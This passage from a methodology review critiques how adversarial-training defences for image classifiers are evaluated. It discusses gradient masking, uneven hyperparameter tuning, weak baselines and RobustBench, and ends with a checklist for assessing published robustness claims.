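Pan and Yao write that the rankings are broadly similar across datasets, but NuAT is an exception. It is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but has the lowest AutoAttack score in the benchmark on both CIFAR-100 (14.41%) and Tiny-ImageNet (10.20%). Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 also varied by 14 points between seeds, so training had probably gone wrong in at least one run. LIET does much better on these two datasets, trailing averaged PGD training by 0.26 points on CIFAR-100 and leading it by 0.11 on Tiny-ImageNet. Chance could explain both differences. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET took only 40% as long as PGD training, which is stronger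 evidence for a fast method than anything in the CIFAR-10 results.

### One recipe for all, or separate tuning

NuAT's collapse could reflect a real weakness or settings that needed adjusting for harder datasets. A shared recipe can't distinguish between these explanations. It shows only which method does best when added to that recipe unchanged. It also limits how far a team can favour its own method, which matters here because Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET.

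Tuning each method separately is meant to show it at its best, but the result then depends on the hyperparameter search. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) illustrates both the benefits and the dangers. It compared two defences designed to increase the margin, the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. The simple one, from Elsayed and colleagues, estimates this distance from the gradient at the image. The complex one, DyART, searches for the nearest boundary point with the FAB attack, concentrates on images with small margins, and computes more accurately how a weight update will move the boundary.

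The study used a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and left out the weight averaging and ten million synthetic images that the original DyART work had used. This was a good control, because the simple method had neither. The study then tested DyART's components on the simple method, including a burn-in period of ordinary training before the margin loss begins and an exponential loss that penalises small margins heavily.

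| Method | Clean accuracy | Self-adjusting PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple method | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB and a softened boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The improved simple method beats DyART by almost 16 points under self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy, one of AutoAttack's four parts. Under the full AutoAttack, the improved method's accuracy is only 0.13%, compared with 33.24% for DyART. The simple method and all its variants were masking their gradients.

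This undermines the study's recommendation of burn-in and the exponential loss as effective ways to increase robustness. The evidence for both comes from the weaker attack. Under AutoAttack, neither had a measurable effect when added to the simple method.

The study plausibly attributes DyART's success to its more accurate margin gradients, but the design doesn't isolate their effect. The arms with FAB appear to have had neither burn-in nor the exponential loss, so no arm had every part of DyART except the gradients. If the gradients help only in combination with the exponential loss, for example, the study would attribute the joint effect to the gradients alone. Isolating their effect would require an arm that used the simple method's gradient calculation and kept the rest of DyART unchanged. Each result also comes from a single network, although no plausible seed variation could explain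 a gap of 33 points.

The study tuned the two methods unevenly. For the simple method, it ran a full search over 36 combinations of learning rate, batch size and loss weight. DyART takes much longer to train, so the study screened 15 combinations for 28 epochs each, only three of which used the DyART loss, and gave the ten best a full run. It took DyART's own settings unchanged from the original paper, which had used different networks. A better search might therefore have raised DyART's score. The simple method's best loss weight was 25, the largest value tried, so a larger weight might have improved its score too.

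The larger fault was that the study chose settings by their accuracy under self-adjusting PGD and used another PGD attack to help decide when to stop training. If a method masks gradients, such a search favours the settings that mask them most, so a larger search budget would probably have made the problem worse. Running AutoAttack on a few hundred held-out images for each method's leading settings would have exposed the problem before the final runs.

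At least the last round of tuning should therefore use an attack as strong as the one in the final test. The comparison can start with a shared recipe and then tune each arm separately. If the new loss beats the baseline under the shared recipe but not after tuning, the recipe probably suited the new loss better than it suited the baseline. If it beats the baseline only after tuning, the paper should include the required settings in its claim and report how many trials it took to find them.

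## Why these controls are often skipped and how to check a published claim

Papers on new defences give fairly direct evidence of three reasons why controls are missing. Controls take extra compute, researchers reuse other teams' recipes and scores, and they tune the new method more heavily than the baseline. Publication incentives probably matter too, but the evidence for that is indirect.

### Causes that leave a trace

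Compute is the easiest obstacle to measure. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one epoch of its defence, HICAT, takes 0.176 hours for a WRN-28-10 on an RTX 4090 graphics card. At that rate, a 100-epoch run takes 17.6 hours, and an 80-run factorial design would occupy one card for about 59 days.

But compute time doesn't explain why so many papers train each arm only once. Two arms with three seeds each would take about four and a half days on the same card. Gonçalves and colleagues tested their A3 module, seven rival modules and the plain network on three datasets, with two architectures and three training methods. That makes 162 networks with one score each, and the same number of runs would have been enough for 32 arms with five seeds each. Testing so many combinations does have some value, because A3 beat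 the plain network under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method, which is very unlikely to be luck. But A3 could also win every time if the training recipe were weak for the plain network in every combination.

Training recipes spread because teams want their results to be comparable with earlier ones. Gonçalves and colleagues took their training settings from previous papers on similar modules, citing fairness. This is sensible, but if the baseline in the first paper was undertrained, the baselines in later papers will be too. Reusing published scores saves even more compute but adds the risk that the copied number is wrong or comes from a different set-up.

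The A3 paper also shows uneven tuning. Gonçalves and colleagues ran the rival modules with the official code and the settings their developers recommended, but for A3 they compared eight scaling formulas, five placements in the network and a range of values for four other settings. They made these comparisons with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is also one of the main test cases. The chosen formula scored 47.28% under AutoAttack, and the other seven averaged 46.62%. The paper mentions no held-out images, so the search may have favoured choices that happened to suit the test set. This can't fully explain A3's gain, because even the average formula beat the plain network by 2.3 points.

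In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) complain more broadly that many fast adversarial-training methods "hide large tuning costs". They used the same settings for their own method throughout and gave each rival the best configuration from earlier work. On PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, N-FGSM, a well-known fast method, kept 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA kept 35.54%. They then searched for better settings for the rivals, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

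This is good evidence that a configuration tuned on CIFAR-10 can fail elsewhere, but weaker evidence about how earlier researchers behaved. Teymourian and colleagues also have an interest in making the complaint, because SORA's main selling point is that it needs little tuning.

The role of incentives is more conjectural. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed failure to identify the source of empirical gains as one of four common faults in the field, as when a paper credits a new architecture for an improvement that came from hyperparameter tuning. They suggested several causes, including rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers and rewards for strong results, but labelled these as speculation. A seven-point gain is plausibly easier to publish than a one-point gain, but showing that this leads researchers to omit controls would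 require evidence such as a comparison of accepted and rejected papers, or a survey of what teams ran but didn't report.

### Fields where better baselines erased the gains

Researchers in four other areas of machine learning have retested published methods against properly tuned baselines. In each case, much of the reported progress disappeared.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) gave every semi-supervised method they tested and the purely supervised baseline the same WRN-28-2 network and 1,000 tuning trials each. An earlier paper had reported that one method, the Π-model, cut the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the matched test, it cut the error from 20.26% to 16.37%. The gain fell from 22.5 percentage points to 3.9, and the baseline's lower error accounted for 14.6 of the 18.6 points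 lost.

Domain generalisation means training classifiers to work on kinds of images they haven't seen, such as sketches after training on photographs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared fourteen algorithms on seven datasets, tuning each algorithm with the same random search over settings. None beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

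*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) asked a similar question about generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. It tested seven variants on four datasets, with a wide search over settings for each. Most variants reached similar scores given enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat the non-saturating version from the original 2014 paper. The ranking also depended on the tuning budget, so a worse method could rank higher if it had more trials.

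Papers on metric learning, in which a network learns to place similar images close together, had claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) used the same network, batch size and augmentation for every loss, tuned each loss by the same automatic search, and selected settings by cross-validation instead of on the test set. They concluded that the real improvement over time was marginal at best.

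The semi-supervised methods still beat their baseline, though by much less than before. Adversarial training seems closer to that case than to domain generalisation, because the TRADES lead over PGD training shrank from nine points to about one under matched settings. These results therefore don't show that new robustness methods are worthless, but the four studies do show that a whole field can overestimate its progress for years while its researchers follow normal practice.

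### What RobustBench fixes and what it leaves free

RobustBench standardises the test. Its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks uses the same 8/255 perturbation limit for every network, and Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the submitting team's score. A new entry needs a public paper and the network's weights. A team that doesn't share the weights can get a temporary place by reporting its own AutoAttack score, which the leaderboard marks as unverified.

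The leaderboard's rules exclude networks whose gradients are zero, networks whose output is random, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Each of these features can make standard attacks fail without making the network more robust. Croce and colleagues accept that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard against some real defences, and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test for such networks appears.

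AutoAttack also displays a warning when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient attacks did. A defence by Xiao and colleagues prompted this warning. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack found 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered this to 7.40%. The leaderboard reports both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score anyone has found.

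Models in the list by Croce and colleagues can differ in almost everything about training, including architecture, data, computation, tuning effort and choice of checkpoint. Filtering by architecture therefore doesn't produce a controlled comparison. The robust accuracy of the list's sixteen WRN-34-10 networks ranges from 44.83% to 62.83%.

Filtering a leaderboard by extra data can also mislead. The version shown in the RobustBench paper marks the third-placed network as using no extra data, but according to a note under its title, the network trained on a million synthetic images. Someone looking for methods that use only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images has to read the notes as well as the column.

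There is still a strong case for ranking complete systems, because someone deploying a robust classifier cares how well the whole system works and may not care which part is responsible. One entry combines a ResNet-152 with a WRN-70-16 and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. A WRN-70-16 on its own reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. The combination could be the better choice for a user who values clean accuracy and can run two networks.

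The collection also helps people who design attacks. Before it existed, they commonly tested on two public networks per dataset, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had overfitted to those two. A ranking of whole systems can also reveal broad patterns. When Croce and colleagues wrote, the best entries were still forms of PGD training with additions such as extra data, early stopping and weight averaging.

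Croce and colleagues also hope the leaderboard will identify the most successful training ideas, but its rules are not enough for that. Pan and Yao call the result a "crisis of comparability" and built their benchmark in response. The leaderboard and the benchmark serve different purposes, and it is a mistake to cite a leaderboard position as evidence for one component of a system.

### When incomplete controls are defensible

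A full grid is often a poor use of compute for exploratory work. If a team has an unusual idea and enough compute for six runs, it may learn more by trying the idea in three forms than by measuring one form precisely. Most ideas fail, so running careful controls for all of them would leave less compute for the good ones. Lipton and Steinhardt similarly concede that removing components one by one is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and can be impractical.

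A combined recipe can also be a contribution even when nobody knows which part matters. The 2020 record by Gowal and colleagues came from combining a larger network with several ordinary training choices, and others could use the recipe immediately.

These are good reasons for running incomplete experiments, but they don't justify drawing strong claims from them. A team can report that "this recipe reaches 55%" with only a sound evaluation, but to report that "our loss improves robustness by two points" it needs a comparison model trained equally well without the loss. A team without the compute to train that second model can still publish the first claim. If a team has enough compute for dozens of comparisons with rival methods, limited compute is a weak reason to skip a well-trained baseline.

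### A procedure for readers

A reader with the paper and the code can usually find the main problems without training anything.

1. Write down the exact claim and the two scores behind it. Use the AutoAttack scores if the paper has them.
2. List the settings of both arms from the configuration files, including the stopping rule and any averaging of weights. Include every additional network used in training and the data it was trained on.
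3. Find out where the baseline score came from. The team may have tuned the baseline, run someone else's code with its default settings or copied a number.
4. Look up the best outside score for the same baseline on the same architecture. If the paper's baseline is several points lower, find out why before considering the new method.
5. Compare the gain under PGD with the gain under AutoAttack. A much larger gain under PGD suggests gradient masking.
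6. Search the ablations for an arm with the new component switched off, or replaced by something of equal size that shouldn't help.
7. Reduce the claim to the difference that the remaining evidence supports.

If a network's weights are released, readers can also run the full AutoAttack on it with one command from RobustBench's library. The full test set is worth using because small samples give noisy scores. The library's tutorial runs two of AutoAttack's four parts on 50 images and gets 52.0% for a network whose full score is 59.53%. Using fewer attacks should have raised the score, so the drop must come from the small sample, which has a standard error of about seven points.

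The examples below use two defences from 2026, A3 (the signal-scaling module) and HICAT. HICAT changes only the training. It perturbs images to make the network more confident in the right class, then uses the resulting outputs as targets. Because some of that confidence may come from the background, another small network estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads, and HICAT uses this estimate to adjust how much of the background's contribution it removes.

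| Check | A3 | HICAT |
|---|---|---|
| Settings stated as shared | Epochs, learning rate, weight decay, batch size, training attack | Epochs, learning rate, weight decay, training attack |
| Important details not stated | Checkpoint rule, variation between runs | Checkpoint rule, batch size, variation between runs |
| Source of rival scores | Official code with recommended settings | Mostly retrained under the shared recipe |
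| Tuning of the new method | Searches on a main test case | Searches on a main test case |
| Component of equal size | No direct test, but two informative variants | No direct test, but the same losses with fixed weights |

### A3: most of the gain remains with the module off

A3 raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 by 3.00 points. In an unusually useful ablation, Gonçalves and colleagues trained the network with A3 and then switched the module off for testing.

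| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Twenty-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off at test time | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

With the module off, the network keeps 2.44 of the 3.00 points gained under AutoAttack. Switching the module on adds only the remaining 0.56, but it adds 7.10 points under PGD. The rescaling at test time therefore seems mainly to obstruct PGD, and the training losses are a more likely source of the real gain. The paper's own checks showed no sign of gradient masking, since accuracy fell with more steps and larger perturbations, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks. An additional test that takes little compute would be to build the attack with the module off and then classify the resulting images with it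 on.

No arm includes a dummy module of equal size, but two variants give further evidence that A3's few extra parameters don't explain the gain. When Gonçalves and colleagues placed A3 after the first block of the ResNet-18, where its weight matrix should have only 64 × 64 entries, the network still scored 47.02% under AutoAttack. When they replaced the smooth mask with a hard threshold, the network scored 46.83%. A hard threshold passes no gradient back to the matrix, so the matrix was never trained unless the code works around this.

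The baseline is the larger problem, because plain PGD training and plain TRADES with a good recipe both beat the A3 versions trained with the A3 paper's recipe. On WRN-34-10, the A3 paper reports 48.18% for PGD training and 51.62% for A3. Pang and colleagues got 52.19% from PGD training alone on the same architecture, with the same weight decay and batch size. For TRADES, the A3 paper reports 49.33% alone and 51.41% with A3, while Pang and colleagues got 53.83% without A3.

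Robust overfitting is a plausible reason. The A3 recipe trains for 25 epochs after first lowering the learning rate at epoch 75, whereas Pang and colleagues trained for ten epochs after the first drop and kept the best checkpoint. If the A3 paper used the final weights, its baselines trained long enough to overfit. Their high clean accuracy is consistent with overfitting, at 87.57% for PGD training compared with 86.07% in Pang and colleagues' study. The published code should show which checkpoint the team used.

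The evidence supports only the claim that training with the A3 module and its losses improves robustness under this recipe, mostly through its effect on the learned weights. It doesn't show that A3 improves on PGD training done well. Testing that would take two arms with checkpoints chosen on held-out images, a small addition to 162 networks.

### HICAT: a matched comparison with low baselines

Luo and colleagues trained HICAT and seven rivals on WRN-28-10 under one stated protocol. HICAT reached 54.56% under AutoAttack, 1.46 points above DHAT, their own earlier method. The main table has no results for plain PGD training or TRADES, although HICAT adds its new terms to a loss of that kind. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 54.44% on this architecture using TRADES, ordinary crops and averaged weights. They trained for four times as many epochs, so the comparison isn't equal in training compute,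 but it suggests that a standard method could reach HICAT's score.

Comparing the paper's scores for rival defences with the RobustBench model list reveals more. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also trains against small changes to the network's weights. The networks trained on generated data are from Gowal and colleagues (2021).

| Comparison | HICAT | Rival in the HICAT paper | Rival on RobustBench |
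|---|---|---|---|
| AWP on WRN-34-10 | 56.20% | 53.90% | 56.17% |
| Generated data on WRN-28-10 | 61.32% | 61.38% | 63.38% |
| Generated data on WRN-70-16 | 62.17% | 62.20% | 66.10% |

For AWP, the difference may come from retraining under the shared 100-epoch recipe. A shared recipe is a legitimate control, but HICAT's lead then shows only that it does better under that recipe, since the released AWP network is just 0.03 points behind. HICAT still leads by about two points in clean accuracy.

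The other two rows are harder to explain. The HICAT paper lists the rival networks with their original 100 million images and 2,000 epochs, so their scores should match the public ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that HICAT comes within 0.06 points of these networks using far fewer images and epochs. Against the networks' RobustBench scores, HICAT trails by 2.06 and 3.93 points. HICAT may still be efficient, but it doesn't nearly tie these networks unless there is a reason for their lower scores that the paper omits.

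The experiment with 500,000 unlabelled photographs supports the same conclusion. With these images, HICAT scored 57.55% on WRN-28-10, while the 2019 network from the paper that introduced the images scores 59.53% on the same architecture.

HICAT also brings in information through its additional networks. The masks that separate object from background come from a robust ResNet-18 that Luo and colleagues downloaded from RobustBench. They don't say which one, and at least one ResNet-18 listed there comes from a paper about training on generated data. Replacing these masks with ones from SAM, a segmentation model trained on a large outside collection of images, raised HICAT's score by 1.54 points to 56.10%, a gain larger than HICAT's lead over DHAT. A fair baseline for the SAM version would need the same masks.

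The paper's best-controlled result compares ways of weighting the background. With the same losses but one fixed weight for all images, the network scored 52.99%, slightly below DHAT. One weight per class gave 53.73%, and one per image gave 54.56%. Because architecture and training are matched, the 1.57-point difference between the fixed and per-image weights is reasonable evidence that adjusting the background weight helps.

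However, it comes from single runs, and the ResNet-18 ablation gives some idea of how much those vary. One arm appears to have the background estimator but neither of the losses that use it. According to the paper's formulas, this arm should train exactly like the one with no additions, but it scored 48.70% and the other scored 48.21%. If that half-point difference is due to chance, the 0.83-point difference between class weights and image weights is uncertain.

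The fixed weight was also 0.5, which may not be the average of the estimated weights, so part of the gain could come from removing more or less background overall. Shuffling the estimated weights among the training images would test this, because it would keep their average and spread but remove any information about the individual image. If the network still scored about 54.5%, the estimator would not be the reason for the gain.
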